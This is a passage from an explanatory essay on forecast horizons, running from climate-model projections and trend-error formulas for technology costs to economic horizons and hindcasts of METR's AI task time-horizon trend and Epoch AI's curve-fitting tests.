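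The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, took a similar view in its sixth assessment report of 2021. To produce its range for future global temperature, it combined the CMIP6 projections with observed warming and a separate estimate of the climate's sensitivity, which drew on physical theory and evidence from past climates. The resulting range depends on expert judgement about how to combine the evidence, but unlike the raw CMIP6 spread, it does not weight every submitted model equally.

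### How accurate were old projections?

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues examined 17 global temperature projections published between 1970 and 2001. They compared each projection's rate of warming after publication with the observed rate, up to 2017 or the projection's last year. This is a stronger test than a hindcast, because modellers often adjust their models knowing past temperatures.

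Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, meaning that the 95 percent interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Four of the others showed too much warming and three too little.

Some of these errors came from wrong guesses about emissions, which depend on human behaviour and not on atmospheric physics. The researchers therefore also compared the warming per unit of forcing:

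implied warming for doubled carbon dioxide = 3.7 × warming ÷ change in forcing

Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

The best-known case is the 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues at NASA. Their middle scenario, which they thought the most plausible, overestimated warming by about 54 percent, partly because its forcing grew 27 percent faster than actual forcing. After correcting for this difference, the projection still gives about 21 percent too much warming per unit of forcing, which is within the uncertainty. The correction raises the projection's skill score from 0.48 to 0.79.

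The correction can also show that a forecast was accurate by luck. A 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell had a skill of 0.91 for temperature but only 0.41 for warming per unit of forcing. RealClimate's *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019), by one of the study's co-authors, explains that Mitchell assumed too sensitive a climate and too little forcing, and the two errors cancelled. Average skill over all 17 projections was 0.69 both before and after the correction, because it lowered some scores and raised others. The correction works badly when the assumed forcing changes over time very differently from the real forcing, as in Hansen's lowest scenario, where forcing stops rising after 2000.

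These results are good evidence that climate models can forecast global temperature decades ahead. But they amount to fewer than 17 independent tests, since three of the projections come from Hansen's 1988 model. A projection with a short record can also pass because the uncertainty is large. The 95 percent interval for the 2001 projection's skill, for example, runs from 0.15 to 0.98. And global temperature is unusually easy to forecast. Hawkins and Sutton expect the signal to be weaker, relative to the uncertainty, for almost any other climate variable.

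### Skill against a moving baseline

The average skill of 0.69 uses "no change" as the reference forecast. For a projected rate of warming, the score is roughly

skill = 1 − |projected rate − actual rate| ÷ actual rate

A projection has positive skill relative to a "no change" forecast if it gets the direction right and its rate is less than twice the observed rate. This was more impressive in 1970 than in the 1990s. In 1970 scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, so extending the recent trend would have predicted more cooling and done worse than "no change". By the 1990s the warming was visible, and a forecaster could have beaten "no change" just by extending the trend. For the later projections, a continued trend would have been a harder and more informative reference.

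The same problem arises when the reference is an old average. Suppose that global temperature rises by b = 0.02 °C a year and that single years scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of σ = 0.12 °C, the typical figure in Hawkins and Sutton's models. A forecaster who knows the trend and nothing else has a mean squared error of σ². An average centred L years before the target year has an error of about σ² + (bL)², because it is also too cold by bL. Using squared errors, the forecaster's skill is

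skill = (bL)² ÷ (σ² + (bL)²)

| Centre of the reference average | Skill from knowing only the trend |
|---|---|
| the target year | 0 |
| 5 years earlier | 0.41 |
| 15 years earlier | 0.86 |
| 35 years earlier | 0.97 |

A 30-year average that ended last year is centred about 15 years in the past. This forecaster scores 0.86 against that average without knowing anything about why one year is warmer than the next. The effect hardly matters for tomorrow's weather in one town, where a scatter of 3 °C would reduce the skill from the trend to only 0.01.

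If the reference average stays fixed, it falls further behind the changing climate as the lead time grows, so the forecaster's measured skill rises and the test never detects a skill horizon. The same happens with any steadily growing quantity.

Forecasters can account for a shifting baseline by including the trend in the reference forecast. A forecaster who knows only the trend then has a skill of zero, and any positive score reflects further knowledge. This works only while the trend continues. If the trend changes, the reference becomes inaccurate too, and a forecaster can beat it simply by being more cautious.

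### The hawkmoth effect

All of these methods assume that a model with slightly wrong equations will give only slightly wrong probabilities. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* that this assumption is unsafe. They call the danger the "hawkmoth effect", a name Erica Thompson coined by analogy with the butterfly effect.

Their example is a pond of fish. Let r be the population as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. A forecaster believes that each week

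next r = 4r(1 − r)

but the true rule is

next r = 0.9 · 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 · (16/5) · r(1 − 2r² + r³)

The two rules never differ by more than 0.005 in one week. Frigg and colleagues took 1,024 starting values close to the true one and ran each under both rules. After two and four weeks, the two ensembles gave similar probabilities. After eight weeks they hardly overlapped, so the forecaster was confident of outcomes that would not happen. This timing is what one would expect from chaos, because errors under the forecaster's rule double about once a week on average, and seven doublings turn 0.005 into 0.64.

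When the test was repeated from 2,048 random starting points, the eight-week probabilities agreed in only about a quarter of cases. Almost half the cases were about as bad as the original example, so that result was not due to an unlucky choice of starting point.

Even the four-week forecasts were costly to rely on. Frigg and colleagues imagined a casino that had £1 million in capital and used the forecasts to set its odds. The gamblers had no more information than the casino and followed simple rules, such as always betting a tenth of their money on outcomes within a certain range of odds. In all 2,048 simulations, the casino went bankrupt within 40 rounds, usually after just a few.

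Frigg and colleagues consider this worse than the butterfly effect because an ensemble can represent uncertainty about the starting state, but they see no comparable remedy for equations of the wrong form. They conclude that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction should first show that it is "structurally stable", meaning roughly that a small change to its equations changes its behaviour only a little. They concede that they know of no rigorous proof that a model without this property must give wrong probabilities.

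The example is harsher than real forecasting because its forecaster varies only the starting values, while weather services also vary the model and correct their ensembles against past errors. The example also matters less for climate than for weather. By weeks 16 and 32 the two ensembles looked similar again, because both had settled into their long-run statistics, the subject of Lorenz's second kind of prediction. Frigg and colleagues reply that similar rules need not have similar long-run statistics.

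In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) accept that small differences between models sometimes matter more than the starting state. A week or more before Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012, ECMWF's ensemble predicted that the storm would hit New York, while the American ensemble predicted that it would go out to sea. But Nabergall et al. report that modellers rarely see this when they make small changes to a model, such as adjusting a parameter, and they deny that the mathematics shows it is normal.

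Nabergall and colleagues object that the analogy with the butterfly effect fails. The butterfly effect is fast and applies to almost all starting states near the true one. A lack of structural stability does not mean that almost all similar models behave differently, or that they do so soon. It is also unclear what "almost all" would mean for models, because there is no natural way to measure what share of possible models a group makes up. They therefore reject the demand that modellers prove stability first, and want evidence case by case.

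They also write that model error is the main source of error growth in weather forecasts. That is hard to reconcile with the experiments by Craig and Selz, in which a better starting state extended the forecast range far more than a perfect model did. Model error and errors in the starting state are difficult to separate, though, because weather services use the model to estimate the starting state.

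In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) reply that these criticisms fail. They claim that if a model is structurally unstable, errors in its form limit in principle how far its probabilities can guide decisions. This is narrower than the 2014 paper's claim that even the slightest such error compromises a nonlinear model's predictions. The narrower claim leaves open how many models in use are structurally unstable and how soon the instability would matter.

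The record of old projections suggests that global temperature is not very sensitive to errors in a model's form. The models from before 1988 were simple calculations of the Earth's energy balance, with no moving atmosphere, yet most of them projected the warming well. These models were not chaotic, so their success does not refute the mathematical argument. Other quantities may be much more sensitive. Nabergall and colleagues point out that some models predict a massive collapse of the North Atlantic's overturning circulation as the world warms, while others that mix the ocean in a similar way do not. Those forecasts can't be scored because no such collapse has occurred in modern times.

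## Can a trend that is not chaotic have a forecast horizon?

A trend that is not chaotic can still have a forecast horizon. Forecasts of a steady trend get worse with lead time because random shocks add up and forecasters have to estimate the growth rate from limited data. These errors never level off, although, unlike small errors in a weather forecast, they do not double at regular intervals.

Some of the best evidence on how fast forecast errors grow comes from the costs of ordinary technologies. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) gathered cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to milk and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Costs typically fell by about 39 percent a year for transistors, 10 percent for solar panels and 2 percent for American milk.

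### How the errors grow

A cost that falls by the same percentage every year follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Real costs scatter around such a line, and how far ahead they can be forecast depends on whether the deviations last. Suppose a factory fire raises a product's price by 10 percent. The fire hardly matters for a forecast ten years ahead if the price soon returns to the old line, but if all later price cuts start from the higher level, the price stays 10 percent above that line permanently.

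Farmer and Lafond assume that deviations last. Their model is a random walk with drift:

next value = this value + μ + shock

The value is the logarithm of the cost, and μ is the average step per year. The shock is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K. The forecaster averages the last m steps to estimate μ, then extends a line at that rate from the latest value. After t years, the error is

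error = t · (μ − estimated μ) + sum of t shocks

If the shocks are independent, the variance of their sum is K²t. The estimated μ is an average of m steps, so its variance is K²/m, and multiplying it by t multiplies the variance by t². The estimate depends only on past shocks and the sum only on future ones, so the two variances add up:

expected squared error = K² · (t + t²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks. More past data cannot reduce it, because it would remain even if the forecaster knew μ exactly. The second term comes from the error in the estimated growth rate, whose effect on the forecast grows every year. The two terms are equal when t equals m, so when a forecast extends further ahead than the record goes back, most of the expected squared error comes from having the wrong growth rate.

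For example, with a K of 0.10 (a typical shock of about 10 percent a year) and five past steps, the typical error is about 12 percent after one year, 37 percent after five years, and a factor of 2.7 after 20 years.

This growth is much slower than in a chaotic system, and better information extends the horizon more. Halving the initial error in a weather forecast adds one doubling time to the horizon, about 1.5 days. In Farmer and Lafond's model, halving K makes the tolerance horizon two to four times as long. But if the shocks are real events, more careful measurement can't halve K.

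The formula needs two corrections. The first is needed because the forecaster also has to estimate K, and a short record sometimes gives an estimate that is far too low. Relative to the estimated K², the average squared error is (m − 1)/(m − 3) times what the formula implies. This factor is 2 with five past steps and about 1.1 with 24.

The other correction is for autocorrelation, which here means that an unusually good year tends to follow another good year. Farmer and Lafond represent this by adding a fraction θ of last year's random disturbance to this year's. Successive shocks then reinforce each other more often than they cancel out. With a long record and a long lead time, this multiplies the expected squared error by about

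(1 + θ)² ÷ (1 + θ²)

which is 1.9 when θ is 0.63. Some autocorrelation may come from the data themselves, because many of the costs are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk makes its steps look correlated.

### How well the formula matched past errors

Farmer and Lafond tested this with hindcasts. For each technology, they took every run of six consecutive years, which gives five steps, and forecast each later year up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the estimated K so that they could pool errors from technologies as different as milk and transistors.

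Many of these forecasts overlap, so their errors are not independent. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated many artificial datasets with as many years for each technology as the real data, made forecasts from them in the same way, and checked whether the real errors lay within the simulated range.

The errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts, but without autocorrelation the predicted squared errors were about half the actual ones. With θ at 0.63, the predictions matched at all 20 lead times, although the one-year errors were at the edge of the range. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it gave the best match, so the overall size of the errors is not an independent test. The agreement across 20 lead times is more convincing because a single value of θ had to fit all of them.

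When they instead measured θ directly in each series, the weighted average was only 0.25, and their tests rejected that value. Forecast ranges based on it would have been too narrow. The higher value may partly make up for something the model leaves out, such as growth rates that change over time.

Progress was slightly slower than predicted at long lead times. The bias was statistically detectable only at lead times beyond 11 years, and few of the records are long enough to test forecasts that far ahead.

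Farmer and Lafond also varied the number of past steps, from four to 16. Longer records gave smaller errors, roughly as the formula predicts. If growth rates had changed often, the oldest data would have been misleading and a shorter record might have worked better. Some of the technologies had clear trend breaks, but these were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts overall. Trend breaks have already appeared in AI capability, and there they may be large or common enough to do so.

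The formula assumes that μ never changes. If μ instead takes a small random step of typical size s each year, even a forecaster who knows today's μ exactly will have an additional squared error of about s²t³/3, which eventually exceeds both of the other terms. Farmer and Lafond saw no strong sign of this faster growth in error within 20 years.

The choice of technologies probably makes the results look better than a forecaster could have achieved at the time. Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. Someone forecasting partway through would not have known which ones to exclude. Most of the remaining technologies are chemicals, and many of their cost records come from a book published in 1972.

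Technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. Across the 53 technologies, K is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, with both measured in logarithms. K is therefore about 0.10 for a technology that improves at 0.10 a year and 0.40 for one that improves at 0.50. The future values of a fast trend are harder to predict to within a given factor, even though the trend is easy to see on a chart.

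Farmer and Lafond used the model to forecast the price of solar modules, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013. With 33 past steps, a μ of −0.10 and a K of 0.15, the middle forecast for 2030 is about 15 cents in 2013 dollars. The formula gives an 80 percent chance of a price between 4 and 56 cents, and about a 5 percent chance of a price higher than in 2013.

### Whether better curves extend the horizon

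Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) had already compared several forecasting rules on nearly the same data. Farmer and Lafond report that a generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall at a constant rate over time, roughly tied for first place with Wright's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The earlier study treated deviations from the trend as temporary, and its short-range forecasts were less accurate on average.

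*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) applied the same kind of error test to Wright's law and Moore's law, and found Wright's law only slightly more accurate even though it uses more information. In the vast majority of cases, their forecasts erred in the same direction and by a similar amount, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this research at the Institute for New Economic Thinking in Oxford. Newer work from the same institute forecasts how much people use a technology. Use cannot grow exponentially forever, and it often follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, and then levelling off at a ceiling. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that solar panels will supply about 85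 petawatt-hours of energy a year by 2050, with a 90 percent range of 18 to 290. The top of that range is 16 times the bottom, compared with about four times for wind, whose range is 4 to 17 petawatt-hours.

An S-curve adds another source of error, because early data contain little information about where the ceiling will be. *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford thesis, finds that standard fitting methods put the ceiling too low. The forecast then levels off too early, for reasons unrelated to chaos. A random walk with drift can produce the opposite error, because it has no ceiling and its error formula cannot allow for one.

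### Why "no change" never gives a date

The random walk model also shows what happens if someone measures the skill of a trend forecast against "no change". The "no change" forecast ignores the drift, so after t steps it is off by μt as well as by the sum of the shocks. The two expected squared errors are:

"no change" forecast: K²t + μ²t²

trend forecast: K²t + (K²/m)t²

The first terms are the same because neither forecast includes the future shocks. Only the t² terms differ, and which of them is larger does not depend on t. If μ² is greater than K²/m, the trend forecast has the smaller expected error at every lead time, so its skill horizon against "no change" is infinite. If μ² is less, the trend forecast has the larger expected error at every lead time, and the horizon is zero.

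The condition is met when there are more than (K/μ)² past steps. For solar modules that is 2.25, so three yearly steps are enough for the trend forecast to do better on average. Aluminium has a μ of about −0.02 and a K of about 0.08, so it needs more than 16 steps.

Measured with squared errors, the skill is

skill = (μ² − K²/m) · t ÷ (K² + μ²t)

When this is positive, it rises with lead time. An example with invented numbers shows how misleading that can be. Suppose a capability doubles every four months on average, so μ is 0.25 doublings a month, and the record contains 24 monthly steps. Suppose also that K is 0.5 doublings for one month, so the typical shock over t months is 0.5√t doublings.

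| Lead time | Skill against "no change" | 80% range, as a factor either way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.17 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 0.50 | 3.4 |
| 12 months | 0.63 | 6.6 |
| 24 months | 0.71 | 22 |
| 60 months | 0.78 | about 620 |

The forecast has its best skill score in the table at five years, but its 80 percent range there runs from about 1/620 of the central estimate to 620 times it. The skill score rises only because the error of a "no change" forecast grows even faster than the error of this one.

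A forecast that simply extends the trend is a harder reference to beat. Farmer and Lafond tried to improve on it by using the autocorrelation of the shocks, since a good year makes another good year more likely. This reduced the error by only a few percent one year ahead, and by less at longer lead times. A more elaborate forecast could therefore have a finite skill horizon against the plain trend, but that horizon would only tell us when the extra method stops helping, not how far ahead the trend itself is accurate enough to use.

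### A tolerance horizon for a trend

A tolerance horizon answers that question, and the error formula gives it directly. Suppose that a user of the invented forecast wants the 80 percent range to be no wider than a factor of 4 either way, which is two doublings. For a bell curve, an 80 percent range extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the centre. The horizon is therefore the lead time at which

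1.28 · K · √(t + t²/m) = 2

With a K of 0.5 and an m of 24, t + t²/24 has to equal 9.74. Solving the quadratic equation gives

t = 12 · (√(1 + 4 · 9.74/24) − 1) ≈ 7.4 months

Changing one assumption at a time gives these horizons:

| Assumption | Tolerance horizon |
|---|---|
| As above | 7.4 months |
| 48 past steps instead of 24 | 8.3 months |
| Unlimited past data | 9.7 months |
| Shocks half as large | 21 months |
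| Autocorrelated shocks, with θ = 0.63 | 4.8 months |

The amount of data makes little difference here, because most of the error within the first seven months comes from future shocks. The average growth rate μ does not appear in the calculation, so two capabilities with equal shocks and equally long records have the same tolerance horizon, even if one doubles every four months and the other every four years.

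The horizon is quite sensitive to K, and an estimate of K from 24 steps is accurate only to within about 15 percent. If the true K is 15 percent higher than the estimate, the horizon is 5.9 months, and if it is 15 percent lower, the horizon is 9.6 months. It would therefore be a mistake to quote 7.4 months as exact, even if the model were right.

The model might also be wrong about how long deviations last. If values always returned quickly to a fixed line, the K²t term would disappear and the horizon could be much longer. Most of Farmer and Lafond's series are individually too short for the usual statistical tests to distinguish the two cases. Farmer and Lafond prefer the random walk because it gave more accurate hindcasts, especially at short lead times.

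### Horizons in economics

Economists mostly measure horizons for quantities that have a stable average, such as the growth rate of an economy. These have a finite skill horizon even without chaos, because the effect of the current value on later values fades. Suppose each quarter's deviation from average growth is half the previous quarter's plus a new shock. The best forecast of the deviation h quarters ahead is then (½)^h times today's deviation. It explains (½)^(2h) of the variance, which is 25 percent at one quarter, 6 percent at two and 1.6 percent at three.

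John Galbraith calls the lead time at which that share reaches zero the content horizon. Galbraith and Tkacz (2007), in *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, define a forecast's content as its skill relative to the long-run average, measured with squared errors. In the example above, the content keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. A real forecaster has to estimate the average and the rate of fading, and errors in those estimates can eventually make the forecast worse than the average alone. *Content Horizons for Forecasts of Economic Time Series* includes this effect in its formula. Galbraith and Tkacz also report when the content falls below 2, 5 or 10 percent. With known parameters, the example has a horizon of two quarters at the 5 percent level.

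They compared their horizons for American and Canadian data with the longest forecasts in published studies, and found that many studies forecast well beyond the content horizon. They contrasted this with weather services, which usually don't give the public daily temperatures more than seven days ahead. They added that the longer economic forecasts are not necessarily misleading, since a forecast far ahead may be close to the long-run average.

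Statistical tests came later. In *How far can we forecast?*, Breitung and Knüppel (2018) test whether a forecast is better than predicting the variable's average, starting with the shortest lead time and continuing until the forecast fails. They applied this test to the mean of professional forecasts for the G7 countries and the euro area. Their plain-language summary, the Bundesbank's *The trouble with predictions* (2018), reports that forecasts of economic growth were informative for about two quarters and forecasts of consumer price inflation for about three.

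Inflation is probably not easier to predict, though. The growth figures compare each quarter with the one before, while the inflation figures compare each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. A year-on-year figure for the first unknown quarter therefore includes three quarters of price changes that are already known. The Bundesbank estimates that when forecasts of year-on-year inflation are informative for three quarters, forecasts of quarter-on-quarter inflation are informative only for the current quarter.

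For the same reason, the published horizons for economic growth range from one quarter to six. Breitung and Knüppel cite Galbraith and Tkacz, who report a horizon of barely one quarter for quarter-on-quarter growth and about four quarters for year-on-year growth. They also cite another study that reports a horizon of up to six quarters for annual growth.

These tests can also give too short a horizon when there are few past forecasts, as happened with Buizza and Leutbecher's weather horizons. The Bundesbank cites the small sample as one reason central banks might still publish projections three years ahead. Another is that those projections depend on assumed interest rates, so at long lead times they are closer to scenarios than to forecasts.

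The tests also assume a constant average. Forecasts can too easily beat the past average of a trending quantity, such as temperature in a warming climate, so Breitung and Knüppel apply their tests to the changes in such a series. The 2021 version of their paper adds a test against a running average.

For a random walk with drift and independent shocks, the content horizon for changes is zero, because nothing predicts the next change better than the average change. Extending the trend means forecasting that average change at every step. The same trend line can therefore have an infinite skill horizon when measured against a forecast of "no change" but no skill when measured against the average growth rate.

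Diebold and Kilian, in *Measuring Predictability*, avoid an outside reference by comparing a forecast with a longer-range forecast of the same series:

predictability = 1 − (expected error j steps ahead ÷ expected error k steps ahead)

Here k is larger than j, and "error" can mean any penalty the user chooses, such as the squared error. They set k at 40 quarters for American private investment and found a predictability of nearly 80 percent one quarter ahead and 20 percent a year ahead. Beyond two years it was essentially zero. For investment in buildings and other structures, it was still above 20 percent five years ahead.

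This measure also works for trending series, but its value depends on k, the reference lead time that the forecaster chooses. For a random walk without drift, the squared error is proportional to the lead time j, so predictability is 1 − j/k. A forecast four quarters ahead scores 0.90 if k is 40 and 0.50 if k is 8. The score reaches zero only when j equals k, so it shows how gradually forecasts get worse but not when they become too inaccurate to use.

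### Horizons in ecology

*The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* (Petchey and colleagues, 2015) introduced forecast horizons to ecology. *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues, 2024) found that ecologists still rarely report a horizon and use inconsistent terms for it. The 2024 paper uses "forecast limit" for what meteorologists call a horizon, and divides it into three kinds.

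The relative limit is a skill horizon, and the absolute limit is a tolerance horizon. The potential limit assumes the model is perfect and compares its forecasts with its own simulations, so it requires no observations. Wesselkamp and colleagues treat the potential limit as an upper bound. They calculate it for a simulated population with random shocks, the absolute limit for a model of a forest, and the relative limit for a neural network that forecasts soil conditions.

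The soil example shows another way for errors to grow without chaos. Wesselkamp's *Predictability or pondering prediction* describes a test at a site in southern France from February to April. Forecasts of soil temperature were poor at the surface and better further down. The network uses weather data as an input, and uncertainty in that data, rather than in the soil's starting state, appears to be the main limit on the forecasts. Deeper soil depends less on current weather. The forecast horizon for one quantity can therefore come from the horizon for another quantity that it depends on.

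An absolute limit requires a tolerance, and Wesselkamp and colleagues acknowledge that users often don't have one ready. They point to a study of plankton by Massoud and colleagues that shows the limit for a whole range of tolerances, so that readers can look up their own. The same can be done for the invented trend with shocks of 0.5 doublings a month and 24 months of data:

| Largest acceptable 80% range | Tolerance horizon |
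|---|---|
| A factor of 2 either way | 2.2 months |
| A factor of 4 either way | 7.4 months |
| A factor of 10 either way | 16 months |

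## How far ahead have forecasts of AI capability been accurate?

Forecasts of AI capability a year ahead have ranged from almost exactly right to wrong by a factor of about four, and most of the large errors were underestimates. There is little evidence about longer lead times. METR first published its trend in March 2025, so the longest test so far covers 20 months.

### METR's successive doubling times

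In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the task time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They noted that growth looked faster from 2024, perhaps one doubling every three to five months, though they based this on only about six models. That August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

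In January 2026, METR revised its tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and changed 53 others, which brought the total from 170 to 228, and it measured 14 of its 33 models again. The doubling time depends on both the tasks and the starting year:

| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

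The top row did not change, though its revised figure still relies on the original measurements of the three oldest models. In the other rows, progress looks faster on the revised tasks because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The change in tasks therefore explains part of the speed-up between the two columns, but not the speed-up within each column, which appears on a single set of tasks.

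In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months on newer and harder tasks, half of METR's headline figure from 20 months earlier.

METR published three doubling times for the task time horizon on the same day, and they lead to very different forecasts. Over one year, a doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6, one of 131 days by 7, and one of 89 days by 17.

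### A hindcast from March 2025

In March 2025, the best model METR had measured was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a task time horizon of about one hour. A forecaster could have extended the trend from there at the headline rate of seven months, or at four months, the middle of the faster range that Kwa and colleagues mentioned. This is how the two forecasts would have done:

| Lead time | Best model measured | Forecast, 7-month doubling | Forecast, 4-month doubling | METR's measurement |
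|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | GPT-5 | 1.6 hours | 2.4 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 8 months | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 hours | 4 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 11 months | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 hours | 6.7 hours | about 12 hours |
| 20 months | best public model, November 2026 | 7 hours | 32 hours | up to 27 hours |

The first three measurements use the January 2026 tasks, and the last uses the new ones. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

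The seven-month forecast was too low by a factor of 2.2 after five months, 2.4 after eight, 4 after 11 and 3.7 after 20. The four-month forecast was too low by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 over the first 11 months, and slightly too high after 20 months.

For a user who needed accuracy to within a factor of two, the seven-month forecast had failed by month five, though that user would not have known it at the time. GPT-5 scored 2.3 hours on the original tasks, which made the forecast too low by a factor of only 1.4. METR's revision later raised GPT-5's score to 3.6 hours, which increased the forecast's error. On the original tasks alone, the forecast failed by month eight.

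With errors measured in doublings, the forecast that assumed a seven-month doubling time had a skill score, relative to a forecast of "no change", of 0.38 at five months ahead and 0.60 at 20 months. As with the steady trends in the previous section, the skill score rose while the forecast became less useful.

### What the change of tasks does to the comparison

No one can repeat the 20-month comparison on the older tasks, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours on those tasks unreliable. The new tasks also have weaknesses. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR mostly estimated how long the new tasks take people, rather than timing them.

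The January revision gives a rough idea of how much changing the tasks can affect a result. The largest change was a factor of 2.4, for a version of GPT-4. If the new tasks shifted the result by that much in either direction, 27 hours would correspond to between 11 and 64 hours on the January tasks. The seven-month forecast of 7 hours would be too low anywhere in that range. The four-month forecast of 32 hours could be too high by a factor of nearly three or too low by a factor of two. The comparison is therefore good evidence against the seven-month rate but weak evidence for the four-month rate.

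METR's own figures are also not fully consistent. A time horizon of one hour in March 2025, doubling every 3.6 months, would have reached 47 hours by November 2026, but METR's figure is 27. The new tasks may give older models shorter time horizons than the old tasks did, which would lower the start of the line. Growth may also have been uneven, or the fitted line may not pass through either of these two models' time horizons.

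A forecaster can avoid part of this problem by scoring the growth rate instead of the level. If the true doubling time was 3.6 months throughout, a forecast that assumed seven months was too low by a factor of 6.5 after 20 months, which is worse than the 3.7 in the table. Growth rates also seem easier to measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent, while the task time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3.

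### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

The hindcast above follows a single forecast. Epoch AI ran a more systematic test in April 2026, using four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's task time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each, where y is the measure and t is time:

| Curve | Formula or rule | What it implies |
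|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | constant progress |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and other models | a jump and a new rate |
| Bent line | one line, or two that meet at a break | at most one change of rate |
| Line with a logarithm | y = a + t(b + c · ln t) | slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | steady acceleration |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | acceleration that depends on p |
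| Exponential | y = a + b · e^(ct) | ever faster acceleration |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | infinite capability at a finite date |

Epoch AI first fitted each curve to the early data only, then used it to predict the later results. The early data ran up to January 2024 for the task time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. The researchers then added one more result to the early data, refitted the curve, and repeated this until they ran out of data. At each step they calculated the typical error for the next result, and for all results within the next three, six, nine and twelve months. They chose six months ahead as the main test.

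The reasoning split did best on every measure except WeirdML. Reasoning models had jumped ahead of the others and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, the single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML differs from what companies have been training for, because models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI also has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

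Epoch AI ranks the curves in its published conclusions but does not state the typical error at each lead time. It shows the accuracy of each curve only in an interactive chart. The twelve-month error covers every result in the following twelve months, including those from the first few weeks, so it is probably smaller than the error of a forecast for a date exactly twelve months ahead.

The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight, because its formula requires knowing that reasoning models exist and belong on a separate line. A forecaster in January 2024 would not have thought of the split, so its good score shows that it describes the past well, not that anyone could have used it to predict the break.

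Several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the best one on individual measures, and Epoch AI says it therefore cannot determine a precise growth rate. The uncertainty matters more at longer lead times. Suppose one curve has the task time horizon doubling three times a year indefinitely, while another starts at the same rate and gains an extra doubling per year each year. After one year they differ by half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4, which is well within the measurement error for a single model, so a twelve-month test can hardly distinguish them. After three years they differ by a factor of 23.

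### Trend breaks

Reasoning models caused the first clear trend break in these data in 2024, and there may have been a second about a year later. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers with access to the company's internal information estimated how fast its AI was improving. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's progress on the ECI since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI doing AI research.

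If the rate did double, a forecaster who extended the earlier trend forward from October 2025 would have predicted only half the improvement that followed.

The evidence for this second break is weaker than for the first. It comes from one company, Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of it. METR's public task time horizons do not clearly show the break. The doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) reported in November 2026 is longer than the 89 days METR had calculated in January for models since 2024, although the tasks differ.

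If both breaks are real, every two-year forecast issued in 2023 or 2024 spanned at least one of them. Forecasters also recognised the breaks late. Kwa and colleagues suspected the first in March 2025, but Epoch AI did not report strong evidence for it until April 2026, about six months after the second had apparently begun. A forecaster who waits for strong evidence may adopt the new rate around the time it stops holding.

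### Forecasts with a stated range

Few forecasters have published a range for METR's measure together with a date. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who now works at METR, did so on 14 January 2026. Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40.

Cotra started from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra raised this to 24 because recent growth might have been faster.

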